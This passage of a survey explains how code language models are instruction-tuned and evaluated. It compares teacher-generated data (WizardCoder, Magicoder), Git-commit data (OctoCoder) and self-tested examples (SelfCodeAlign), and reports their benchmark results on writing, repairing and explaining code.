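They also found that preference judgements can favour a tuned model that solves fewer problems. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's general examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On a set of maths questions, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's only 0.24% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues' win rates also come from a judge model, so their experiments are good evidence that the altered models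 gave recognisable answers, but much weaker evidence of how often those answers were right.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, seem to have changed more deeply. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models differ in their first choice for the next token. A base model and an ordinary tuned model differ less as the response gets longer, because the text so far already shows the base model what kind of answer it is continuing. A reasoning model's difference from either of those two fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose to around 30%.

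The reasoning model was much larger than the others, which could account for some of the gap. But size can't be the main cause, because a small reasoning model of the same family disagreed with the larger one far less. The models differed mostly on cues such as "wait" and "perhaps". These cues can affect more than style, since a "wait" in a reasoning model can lead to a check that catches an error.

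Part of the dispute is about how much improvement counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace vague terms such as "capability" with a length:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

The program must include whatever it uses to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changed weights. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest working program, but the length of any working program gives an upper limit.

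Some of the programs they found were tiny. On school-level maths problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a few sentences of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The last gains took far larger programs, and the smallest model reached its best maths score only with one of about 6.2 gigabytes. On this account, the supporters are right that a little information produces much of the improvement, but Raghavendra and colleagues are also right that it doesn't produce all of it.

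Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained models with versions that had completed their developers' later training. For the fully trained versions, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved performance. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and later training shortens the program needed to reach it. However, the later training had included data for the same tasks, which may explain some of the effect.

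### What the two views predict for code

If tuning mainly selects a format, a few hundred clean examples should give a code model most of its improvement. A base model should come close to its tuned version when given a well-written prompt, and with enough attempts it should solve nearly every problem the tuned version solves. If tuning also builds ability, scores should keep rising as developers add more and harder examples, and the tuned model should solve some problems the base model never gets right.

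Raghavendra and colleagues' coding results favour the second view on the number of examples. They tuned models on up to 10,000 programming examples and tested them on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests per problem. The score P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 10, for example, ten times as many examples would raise the score by 26%. The gains never stop suddenly, but each further 26% gain takes ten times as much data. The curve is therefore compatible with the finding, discussed in a later section, that 5% of one dataset gave most of the benefit.

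A model's score can rise without the model gaining a new ability, because tuning can make it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Suppose that a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of attempts and its tuned version in 60%. Pass@1 on that problem has risen thirtyfold, but the base model already had an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues found that code improved with more tuning data, but they sorted errors into format and reasoning only for maths and question answering, so we can't tell from their coding curve whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable. Either way, the improvement matters to someone who asks once and uses the result.

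### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a tuned model further. In preference training, each example has a request x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

−log σ(β [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Supervised tuning gives the model only good answers to imitate, whereas DPO also gives it bad ones to avoid.

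Preference training has produced modest gains for code. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, applied DPO and a similar method to five code models. In tuned versions of the models, preference training improved correctness in 51% of cases and qualities such as readability in 53%, with average relative gains of 4.9% and 10.6%. Base models sometimes improved far more, but they generally stayed behind the tuned versions. Llama-3-8B gained 42% in correctness, while CodeLlama-7B lost 40%. Preference training therefore works better after instruction tuning than in place of it.

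Reinforcement learning does not need a reference answer. The model writes its own programs, software runs them against tests, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. In GRPO, one such method, the model writes several answers to the same task, and the update depends on how each one scored relative to the others. A correct function gets full credit whatever its variables are called, so this stage, unlike the earlier ones, trains the model on whether its code works.

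Qwen used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-Coder-Next on everyday coding tasks and on requests with complex instructions. During this training, the average number of steps the model took as an agent rose from 50 to 130. *DRIVE* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also improved a 32-billion-parameter model at competitive programming. Its score rose by 13.0% on one set of weekly contest problems and by 58.3% on a harder set, relative to its score after supervised tuning.

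Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base model, and that the base model could solve some problems the trained one no longer could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to overcome this limit. The researchers first found problems at the edge of a model's ability, added guidance from a teacher, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose along with pass@1. But the teacher supplied reasoning from outside the model, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have found it.

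Supervised tuning may only need to supply the format if reinforcement learning can teach a model to get answers right. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with a one-billion-parameter base model and school maths problems. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. With reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 35.00% of the problems. Supervised tuning beforehand on thousands of correct solutions raised this to 60.71%. Tuning instead on just eight made-up sums, laid out properly but with wrong answers such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised it to 69.30%.

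The exact figure for so few examples may be partly luck, since eight sums with correct answers led to only 60.93%. But nearly all the other small sets of bare sums also beat the full solutions. Correct content did matter before reinforcement learning. When Misra and colleagues corrupted all the solutions in the tuning data, the tuned model's average score fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60%, but that recovery relied on problems with known answers that software could check. A code model can get the same kind of correction where there are tests. Much of what people ask of it, such as a clear explanation or a readable design, has no test, so the quality of the tuning examples matters more for those requests.

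## WizardCoder and instructions written by a stronger model

Good tuning examples take a lot of work to write by hand, because somebody has to think of a realistic task and a competent programmer has to solve it. Many developers of early tuned code models therefore had another model, called the teacher, write both the tasks and the answers. The model that trains on the teacher's outputs is called the student. For WizardCoder, released in 2023, the teacher was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the students were open base models.

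### Self-Instruct and Code Alpaca

The method began with *Self-Instruct*, in which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's base model GPT-3 write its own tuning data, without help from a stronger model. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with a worked answer. Software then prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and GPT-3 added new ones to the list. Prompted with more worked examples, GPT-3 then wrote an answer to each new instruction, along with any input the task needed. A filter dropped new instructions whose wording overlapped heavily with an existing one, and the rest joined the pool of instructions for later rounds.

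The process produced 52,445 instructions. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% came with an acceptable answer. Tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with reference answers. A model can evidently learn the form of an answer from data in which about two in five answers are wrong. When the team replaced the answers with ones from a better OpenAI model, human ratings of the tuned model improved by 10%.

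In *Code Alpaca*, Chaudhary (2023) applied the recipe to programming, using coding tasks as seeds and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. This produced 20,000 examples for less than $200. About 40% include input for the task, such as a database query to amend. Chaudhary released the data but withheld the tuned model's weights, partly because of OpenAI's terms of use, which the next section discusses.

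### Five ways to make a task harder

Luo and colleagues thought that tasks like these were too basic to bring out what a code model could do. Their method, Code Evol-Instruct, asks GPT-3.5 to make an existing task a bit more difficult and suggests one of five ways to do it:

- add a constraint, in about ten extra words;
- replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one;
- add reasoning steps, if the task needs only a few;
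- include a piece of wrong code as a misleading reference;
- demand lower running time or memory use, though not often.

Take the earlier request for a function that returns the longest word in a list, or the earliest such word if there is a tie. In a first round, GPT-3.5 might add the constraint "Ignore words that contain digits, and return None if none remain." In a second round, it might offer this code as a reference:

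```python
def longest_word(words):
    best = None
    for word in words:
        if any(c.isdigit() for c in word):
            continue
        if best is None or len(word) >= len(best):
            best = word
    return best
```

The last comparison should be `>`, because with `>=` a later word of equal length replaces the earlier one. A good answer has to correct the code in the prompt. Base models tend to copy flaws from the prompt, so training on examples like this could plausibly counteract that tendency. But GPT-3.5 also writes the answers, and the procedure doesn't include running them, so an answer that repeats the bug could end up in the training data.

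The examples that Luo and colleagues print show instructions both gaining requirements and drifting from the original task. A database query for clothes first has to exclude one brand, then keep to a price range, and finally handle colours, a sort order and a limit of ten results. A Java class that stores students and their courses becomes a library lending system by the third round.

After each round, the team merged the new examples with Code Alpaca and all earlier rounds, tuned the base model on the whole collection, and tested it on a development set, problems held out to guide training decisions. They planned to stop when the score dropped, and it peaked after three rounds. The final dataset of about 78,000 examples combines Code Alpaca's 20,000 with the 18,800, 19,700 and 19,300 from those rounds.

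### The scores in 2023

Training on this data raised StarCoder's HumanEval score from 33.6% to 57.3%. CodeLlama-Python-34B, a Meta base model with extra Python training, rose from 53.7% to 71.5%. The gains on MBPP were much smaller, from 43.6% to 51.8% for StarCoder and from 56.2% to 61.2% for CodeLlama. In a separate comparison on HumanEval+, the larger WizardCoder scored 64.6% and its teacher 63.4%.

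A special prompt gave StarCoder some of this gain without any tuning. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) lists a HumanEval score of 40.8% for StarCoder with that prompt, which accounts for 7 of the 24 points. The size of the gain also depends on who measured it. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes its scores from a public leaderboard, where the gain was still large, with 51.9% for the smaller WizardCoder and 34.1% for StarCoder. These scores all measure how well the models write new code. The next section covers WizardCoder's record at repairing and explaining code.

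### Does complexity cause the gain?

Luo and colleagues attribute WizardCoder's improvement to the complexity of the evolved tasks. To rule out the effect of simply training on more data, they tuned a fresh copy of the model on each round's tasks separately.

| Tuning data | Examples | Pass@1 on HumanEval | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca | 20,000 | 45.7% | 75 |
| Round 1 only | 18,800 | 56.1% | 92 |
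| Round 2 only | 19,700 | 53.0% | 87 |
| Round 3 only | 19,300 | 54.3% | 89 |
| Round 4 only | 19,000 | 51.2% | 84 |

The number of examples can't explain the jump from Code Alpaca to round 1, since round 1 has slightly fewer. Code Alpaca also came last when the team gave every round the same number of tokens. So the rewritten examples were better training data than the originals.

It is much less clear that the rewritten instructions were better because they were harder. If difficulty were the cause, we would expect the model trained on round 4 to beat the one trained on round 1, but it solved eight fewer problems. A difference of that size could be chance, but even then the table shows no benefit from rewriting after the first round. Merging the rounds worked best, but the merged dataset is more varied as well as harder on average.

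The first round of rewriting probably changed the answers as well as the tasks. Code Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, while the answers to the evolved tasks came from GPT-3.5, and Wang and colleagues had already found that training on better answers to the same tasks improves the model. Tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to the original tasks would separate the effect of the new answers from that of the rewritten tasks.

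Another of the team's experiments suggests that better answers explain only part of the benefit, since most of it remained with a considerably weaker teacher. Luo and colleagues repeated the process using a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model to rewrite the instructions and a version of it tuned on Code Alpaca to answer them. StarCoder tuned on the resulting data scored 55.5%, compared with 59.8% when GPT-3.5 did both jobs and 62.2% when GPT-4 did.

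Later studies give limited support to the idea that more complex instructions help. In *CodeEvo* (2025), five people with programming experience rated tasks before and after Evol-Instruct had rewritten them. They rated the rewritten tasks harder on average, but not consistently. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) tested complexity by selecting existing examples instead of rewriting them. Tuning on the 40,000 examples that a scoring model rated most complex beat tuning on a random selection by 2.1 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Selecting by instruction length worked next best. Complexity probably helps a little, but the WizardCoder experiments show only that one round of rewriting by a capable model improved a rather basic dataset.

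### The Code Llama comparison

Luo and colleagues' main results table also includes a tuned model that did worse than its base. CodeLlama-34B scored 48.8% on HumanEval, while Meta's own tuned version, CodeLlama-Instruct-34B, scored 41.5%, solving twelve fewer problems.

Rozière and colleagues mainly wanted Code Llama - Instruct to be a helpful and safe assistant, so they tuned it on the dialogues collected for Meta's general chat model, few of which involved code. They added about 14,000 coding examples. To make these, they had Llama 2 70B write 62,000 interview-style questions and removed the duplicates. The smallest Code Llama model then wrote tests and ten solutions for each remaining question, and the team kept the first solution that passed. They also mixed in a little pretraining data so that the model wouldn't lose older skills.

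Other results make the fall less serious. The same recipe raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 33.5% to 34.8% and the 13-billion one from 36.0% to 42.7%. The 34-billion model improved on MBPP, from 55.0% to 57.0%. With 100 attempts per HumanEval problem, it solved 93.5%, compared with 93.0% before tuning. The tuned model could evidently still write the solutions, but its most likely answer was wrong more often.

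Two other tuned models started from the same base, CodeLlama-Python-34B, and allow a closer comparison of the data.

| Base model | Tuning data | HumanEval, before and after | MBPP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | General dialogues and about 14,000 tested coding examples | 48.8% → 41.5% | 55.0% → 57.0% |
| CodeLlama-Python-34B | 15,000 machine-written coding examples (Meta, unreleased) | 53.7% → 62.2% | 56.2% → 61.2% |
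| CodeLlama-Python-34B | About 78,000 evolved examples (WizardCoder) | 53.7% → 71.5% | 56.2% → 61.2% |

Instruction tuning has no fixed effect on programming skill. It moves a model towards whatever the tuning examples contain, and general dialogues contain little that helps with HumanEval. The last two rows also show how much a dataset's apparent value depends on the benchmark. WizardCoder scores nine points higher than Meta's experimental model on HumanEval but has no lead on MBPP, although it trained on about five times as many examples.

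Even a small number of coding examples can affect how well a model formats its answers. Rozière and colleagues tuned the 13-billion-parameter model with and without their 14,000 coding examples. When the prompt included three worked examples, the model tuned with the coding examples scored 49.4% on MBPP and the model tuned without them scored 46.2%. When the prompt contained only the request, the scores were 40.2% and 20.4%. The model tuned without coding examples could solve many of the problems but often failed to lay out its answer as asked.

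### Magicoder and real code as a seed

All of WizardCoder's tasks are derived from Code Alpaca, which Wei and colleagues trace back to just 21 seed tasks. They argue that starting from so few tasks and rewriting them with five fixed rules preserves the teacher model's biases and passes them to the model being trained. A model asked to invent programming exercises will probably produce many common ones, such as sorting functions, and few on specialized subjects, such as electric motors.

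The OSS-Instruct method starts each example from a different piece of open-source code. Each snippet is 1 to 15 consecutive lines from one of 80,000 files, half of them in Python and the rest in eight other languages. For each snippet, GPT-3.5 wrote a task inspired by it and a solution. From a few import statements that mention an electric-motor simulator, it wrote a task about training a program to control a motor. From a single shell command, it wrote a task about a Python program that generates an error file. Removing duplicates and problems from benchmarks left about 75,000 examples.

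Tuning on Magicoder's data raised CodeLlama-Python-7B from 37.8% to 60.4% on HumanEval, while a WizardCoder model built on the same base scored 48.2%. Further tuning on 110,000 evolved examples raised Magicoder's score to 70.7%, so the two methods combine well. Magicoder's own examples resembled HumanEval's problems less than the evolved ones did, and Code Alpaca's resembled them most, so similarity to the test probably doesn't explain Magicoder's lead.

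Wei and colleagues also tried training directly on real code, using 75,000 functions paired with the comments that described them. The score on HumanEval+ stayed at 34.1%, whereas OSS-Instruct had raised it to 55.5%. Training on the pairs also lowered the average over six other languages from 29.6% to 24.1%. They attribute the poor results to comments that don't match their functions. The base model had also already trained on plenty of such pairs, so 75,000 more may have added little. The snippets seem to be valuable as a source of topics, which the teacher turns into clear requests with answers that fit them.

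The teacher doesn't have to be stronger than its student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote 20,000 examples by the same method. Mixtral scored 39.6% on HumanEval+, but the student trained on its examples scored 55.5%, the same score it reached with 75,000 examples from GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out skills the base model already had, and that the snippets help the teacher write better solutions than it would unaided. The first suggestion fits the evidence that a little tuning can bring out a lot of existing ability.

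OSS-Instruct corrects the narrow choice of topics but does little about wrong answers. Wei and colleagues kept noisy examples, including some with incomplete solutions, because they thought a model could still learn from them.

### What later researchers kept

Later work still draws on both datasets. Luo and colleagues never released theirs, so other researchers built open reproductions. *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (2025) uses one with about 78,000 examples, alongside Magicoder's dataset. In 2026, Chang and colleagues applied Magicoder's recipe to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track the model's abilities during tuning.

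A later method outperformed the five fixed rules. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a model revises the rewriting instructions as it goes. On CodeLlama-13B-Python, training on data evolved with the fixed rules gained 3.7 points over unevolved data, while the automatic method gained 8.0. The fixed rules had helped StarCoder a great deal, but they gained only 1.2 points on DeepSeek-Coder-Base-33B, a much stronger base model, where the automatic method gained 5.4.

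*QAQ* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as Magpie and WarriorCoder, which drop the seeds and prompt tuned models to produce requests. The resulting data is more diverse but noisier. One request is for code to "convert a gritty sulla matrix", which is not a real term, and the answer is valid code that repeats the phrase. Another is just the greeting "Hi!", followed by an incoherent reply. WarriorCoder has several models compete to answer each request and keeps the best answer, but Lei and colleagues point out that this does little about bad requests.

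### Missing requests and wrong answers

A teacher model can only pass on the kinds of request it produces. Wang and colleagues expected their method to help most with tasks that are common in the pretraining text, and warned that a student model could be brittle on unusual instructions. Code Evol-Instruct's rules make requests more specific or more demanding but never vaguer, although people often send requests that leave out something essential.

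By the third round, the library system task asks for the average reading time of each book, but a lending system records only when a book is borrowed and returned. A careful programmer would ask whether the length of the loan can be used as the reading time. If the teacher model writes a program without asking, the student model learns to guess in cases where it should ask.

The teacher's errors are also hard to remove, because the training loss treats every answer as correct. These errors don't strictly limit the student, as Mixtral's student showed, but the student can learn mistakes the teacher makes consistently. Running tests removes some of these mistakes, but in Rozière and colleagues' coding data, the same model wrote both the tests and the solutions. If it overlooks the rule about ties in the longest-word task, it may write a solution that returns the last of the tied words and tests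 in which no words tie. The wrong solution then passes and becomes a training example.

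## OctoCoder and instructions taken from Git commits

Tuning data can also come from Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Each Git commit records the code before and after a change, along with the programmer's message. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) treated the message as an instruction and the new code as the response. They tuned StarCoder on these pairs, without a teacher model, and named the result OctoCoder.

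### From 4 terabytes to 2 gigabytes

The team began with an archive of GitHub activity up to 2016, which lists more than 145 million commits. They discarded commits with uninformative messages such as "update", "initial commit" or "can't you see i'm updating the time?". They also discarded every commit that changed more than one file, because a message about a single file is usually more specific and most models of the time could work on only one file. After checking licences and removing the code of users who had opted out, they downloaded each file as it was before and after the commit. The resulting dataset, CommitPack, has 57.7 million commits in 350 languages and takes up almost 4 terabytes.

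Most of these messages still don't read like requests. For the tuning set, CommitPackFT, the team kept a commit only if its message met several conditions:

- It starts with a capital letter and an imperative verb from a long list, such as "Add", "Fix" or "Rename".
- It has at least five words.
- It contains no outside references, such as web addresses or issue numbers.
- It contains no phrases typical of careless messages, such as "work in progress" or "put the thingie in the thingie".

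The old and new code together also had to fit into 768 tokens. This left 2 gigabytes in 277 languages. Muennighoff and colleagues give the number of examples as 742,273 in one table and 702,062 in another. Either way, roughly one commit in 80 remained. The size in bytes fell much further because of the length limit. The average file had about 3,270 words before filtering. In the filtered data, the average was 59 words before the commit and 78 after it, so the edit makes up a far larger part of each example.

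A typical example is therefore a small edit to a small file. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the median commit in CommitPackFT changes four lines and has a 43-character message. When the OctoPack team had GPT-4 sort the Python commits by purpose, it classified 26% as new features, 20% as cleanup of existing code, 19% as bug fixes and 13% as tests.

### One commit as a training pair

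One commit in CommitPack has the message "Change to sin() function with noise". It edits a short Python script that plots random points.

| Part of the script | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| x values | `np.linspace(-5, 5, 20)` | `np.linspace(-math.pi, math.pi, 30)` |
| y values | `np.random.normal(0.0, 1.0, x_data.size)` | `np.sin(x_data) + np.random.normal(0.0, 0.1, x_data.size)` |

In OctoCoder's format, the commit message and the old script follow the word "Question", and the complete new script follows the word "Answer", so the model has to reproduce the unchanged lines as well as the edited ones.

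Muennighoff and colleagues print the whole script for a commit whose message mentions only a sine function with noise. The programmer also changed the range of x, raised the number of points from 20 to 30 and cut the noise to a tenth. Nobody could work out these extra changes from the message, yet the training loss rewards the model for predicting them. A developer who asked an assistant for a sine curve might well object to them.

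OctoCoder's tuning used very little of this data. The team drew 5,000 commits at random from six languages. They added 8,587 examples from OASST, a collection of human-written conversations, after removing answers that moralised or refused the request. Training took 35 steps and 2.2 million tokens, about a hundredth of the maximum for WizardCoder.

### Repair, explanation and synthesis

HumanEval tests only whether a model can write a new function, such as one that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. To test other kinds of request, Muennighoff and colleagues built HumanEvalPack, which turns each of HumanEval's 164 problems into three tasks and covers Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust.

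- **Synthesis:** The model receives this description and writes the function, as in HumanEval.
- **Repair:** The model receives a faulty version of the function, some tests and the instruction "Fix bugs in has_close_elements". In this case the function doesn't take the absolute value of the difference, so any negative difference counts as close.
- **Explanation:** The model receives the correct function and has to describe it in at most 213 characters, the length of the original docstring.

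One of the researchers planted all 984 bugs by hand. The faulty functions still run, but each fails at least one test.

Explanations are harder to score because two good ones may share few words. The team therefore had the same model write the function again from its own explanation, then ran the tests on the result. To prevent copying, they first deleted any stretch of 20 or more characters that the explanation shared with the original code.

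An explanation that omits an important detail usually fails this test. For a JavaScript function that returns the even digits between two numbers, the multilingual model BLOOMZ wrote "Generate a list of integers from a to b." The function it then wrote returned every integer in the range. The score is a useful but rough measure of how well a model explains code. A model may explain a function well but lack the programming skill to rebuild it. The prompt for the second step also includes the function's name and parameters, and a name like `has_close_elements` reveals part of the answer.

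### The effect of each kind of data

The team tuned StarCoder on several small datasets and tested each version on Python tasks. One dataset contained about 5,000 examples that StarCoder had generated with the Self-Instruct method. Another, xP3x, was selected from existing code datasets, including ones from programming contests.

| Tuning data | Repair | Explanation | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
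| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| StarCoder's own examples | 23.6% | 0.6% | 43.0% |
| OASST conversations | 23.1% | 34.5% | 46.4% |
| StarCoder's own examples and OASST | 24.9% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| xP3x and OASST | 28.4% | 28.4% | 45.0% |
| Commits and OASST (OctoCoder) | 30.4% | 35.1% | 46.2% |

The choice of data affected explanation most. The answers in StarCoder's own examples were code, and the model tuned on them alone kept answering in code when asked for prose. The model tuned on OASST scored 34.5%, although only about 2.5% of that data contained code. Many xP3x answers are short, and adding them led to explanations that were often too short to rebuild the function from.

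The choice of tuning data hardly mattered for code synthesis. All the tuned models in the table scored between 43.0% and 46.4%, and the best had trained only on the conversations. Some of the gain from tuning probably came from learning the answer format, since a special prompt alone had raised the untuned StarCoder's score. But CodeLlama-34B's HumanEval score fell after tuning mainly on dialogues, so general conversations don't always help.

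Muennighoff and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that the commits are critical for repair. The conversations alone raised the repair score from 8.7% to 23.1%, which is two thirds of OctoCoder's gain. Adding commits raised it another 7.3 points, or about 12 problems. Replacing the commits with xP3x gave a score within two points of OctoCoder's, a difference of about three problems. The team reports one score per mixture and none for commits alone, so the commits' exact contribution is unclear.

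BigCode had already included part of CommitPack in StarCoder's pretraining, with special markers around the old code, the commit message and the new code. When the team put the repair tasks into this format, the untuned StarCoder averaged 30.5% over the six languages, more than OctoCoder's 27.0%. The base model could already repair code about as well as OctoCoder, but a plainly worded request didn't bring out that ability.

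The zero for explanation is similar. The team read StarCoder's first ten Python outputs, found no explanations, and disqualified the model with a score of 0.0%. When they instead used infilling to have it write a missing docstring, it scored 19.4%. For both tasks, tuning made existing abilities available to users who just type a request, and the tuning data determined which requests got a suitable answer.

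### OctoCoder and WizardCoder compared

WizardCoder and OctoCoder both started from StarCoder, but WizardCoder's tuning data came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model in the comparison.

| Task | StarCoder | OctoCoder | WizardCoder | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, Python | 8.7% | 30.4% | 31.8% | 47.0% |
| Repair, six-language average | 13.4% | 27.0% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
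| Explanation, Python | 0.0% | 35.1% | 32.5% | 64.6% |
| Explanation, six-language average | 0.0% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 52.1% |
| Synthesis, Python | 33.6% | 46.2% | 57.3% | 86.6% |
| Synthesis, six-language average | 27.6% | 35.5% | 40.1% | 78.3% |

OctoCoder's small lead in average code repair score comes entirely from C++ and Rust. WizardCoder was slightly ahead in the other four languages. It also explained code better on average and was far better at writing new Python functions. Still, OctoCoder repaired code about as well after much less training.

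Explanation scores rose further in later models. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (Szalontai, Szalay and colleagues, 2024) lists a six-language average of 30.8% for a version of WaveCoder based on StarCoder. WaveCoder's tuning data included explanation tasks.

All the models in Muennighoff and colleagues' tests often failed to repair code. Many returned the faulty function unchanged. WizardCoder did so with a function whose list of planets contained "Jupyter" instead of "Jupiter", while OctoCoder corrected the spelling in one of 20 attempts. GPT-4 fixed an off-by-one error in another function but introduced two new bugs. When given a function that cubed a number, its output described the code as working fine, although the tests in the prompt required the square. OctoCoder fixed that function in 6 of 20 attempts.

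Bugs that required deleting code were the hardest. OctoCoder fixed 16.9% of these in Python, compared with 42.0% of the bugs caused by a wrong operator. WizardCoder fixed 11.0% of the bugs that required a deletion. A plausible reason is that a model rewriting a function mostly copies it, so the next token of the original is still very likely even where the model should leave something out.

The models also did not follow the character limit on explanations. Some stopped far too early, while others wrote so much that the software cut them off before they described what the function did. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the long answers come from training on text that people rated, because human raters tend to prefer longer answers.

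### The case for avoiding a teacher model

WizardCoder's higher scores raise the question of why a developer would do without a teacher model. Muennighoff and colleagues give four reasons:

- OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. The team concede that the effect of this depends on legal interpretation, but they considered WizardCoder unusable for commercial purposes in practice.
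- A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time.
- The method assumes that a more capable model exists, so it offers little to anyone developing the most capable one.
- Training on another model's output can make the student more likely to invent things.

Data written by people also raises licensing questions. The team's filter admitted code under the AGPL and LGPL, which attach conditions to sharing modified versions. It also admitted code with no licence, to which programmers normally keep all rights. BigCode's *commitpackft* page lists the permissive MIT licence for the collection, but that licence alone doesn't determine the terms for the code inside it.

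The main argument for training on a teacher model's output is that it produced models that write better code. WizardCoder scored 57.3% on Python synthesis, while OctoCoder scored 46.2%. That comparison isn't quite fair, because WizardCoder trained on about 78,000 examples and OctoCoder on fewer than 14,000. OctoPack reports no benefit from training OctoCoder for more steps, but it doesn't test a dataset as large as WizardCoder's.

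### Examples that a model writes and tests itself

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, generated tuning data without a teacher model or human-written requests. They started with 250,000 documented Python functions from open-source projects. The base model listed the programming concepts in a function, such as pattern matching, and then wrote a new task that involved them. It answered each task several times and wrote tests for every answer. Software ran the tests and kept one answer that passed.

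The team tuned CodeQwen1.5-7B separately on 74,000 of these examples, on OctoCoder's data, and on each of several datasets with answers from OpenAI's models. This is a better comparison than the one between OctoCoder and WizardCoder because the base model is the same throughout.

| Tuning data for CodeQwen1.5-7B | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.7% |
| OctoCoder's data | People | 50.6% |
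| Evol-Instruct, WizardCoder's method | GPT-3.5 | 59.1% |
| OSS-Instruct, Magicoder's method | GPT-3.5 | 61.6% |
| SelfCodeAlign's tasks | GPT-4o | 65.9% |
| SelfCodeAlign's tasks | CodeQwen1.5-7B itself, with tests | 67.1% |

These results support the view that teacher data is better than commits for training models to write new functions. They also weaken the case for using a teacher, because the model learned at least as much from its own tested answers as from GPT-4o's untested ones.

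Running the tests accounts for part of the gain. In a smaller experiment with 15,600 examples, training on answers that had passed their tests led to a score of 65.2%, compared with 61.6% for randomly chosen answers and 57.9% for answers that had failed. Even training on the failed answers improved the base model by 12 points. Some of them may have been correct, because the model that wrote the answers also wrote the tests, and a wrong test can reject a good answer.

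A much stronger teacher can still help a weak student. StarCoder2-3B scored 35.4% after tuning on its own data and 34.1% after tuning on data from the slightly better Llama-3-8B. Data from the much stronger DeepSeek-Coder-33B raised its score to 42.1%. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model may learn best from its own examples unless the teacher is clearly better. BigCode used the method to produce StarCoder2-Instruct, a tuned model with fully open training data.

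Commit data had a distinct effect on editing. Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 210 editing tasks, and OctoCoder had the best score for fixing bugs, 38.4%, but the worst overall, 30.2%. Tuning CodeQwen on OctoCoder's data raised its bug-fixing score from 34.7% to 36.9% but lowered its score for adding features from 45.6% to 40.6%, even though adding features was the most common purpose of the Python commits in CommitPackFT. There were only 70 tasks of each kind, so the small gain in bug fixing could be chance.

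### What became of commit data

*Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) reports that tuning on CommitPackFT brought only limited improvements in editing. It attributes this to uninformative commit messages and the limited quality and diversity of code on GitHub, and uses edits and instructions written by a language model instead. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025), which builds on CommitPackFT, notes that many commits mix unrelated edits, such as correcting a typo and reorganising a function.

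Zi and colleagues later collected 1.8 million code changes that people had made with Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or Cursor between April and October 2025. The median description has 383 characters, about nine times as many as in CommitPackFT. Tuning DeepSeekCoder-6.7B on the Python changes raised its score on HumanEvalPack's repair task from 39% to 50%, while tuning it on a dataset of human commits raised the score to 45%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B stayed at 34%. The descriptions still summarize finished changes, and the dataset doesn't include the requests that developers typed.

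Training on agent-written commits also brings back the dependence on commercial models that OctoCoder's developers wanted to avoid, and possibly the conflict with terms of use. CommitPack ends in 2016, before programmers had such tools, but anyone who collects recent commits will also collect machine-written code. Filtering it out is difficult because programmers can switch off the signatures that Zi and colleagues use to identify agents.

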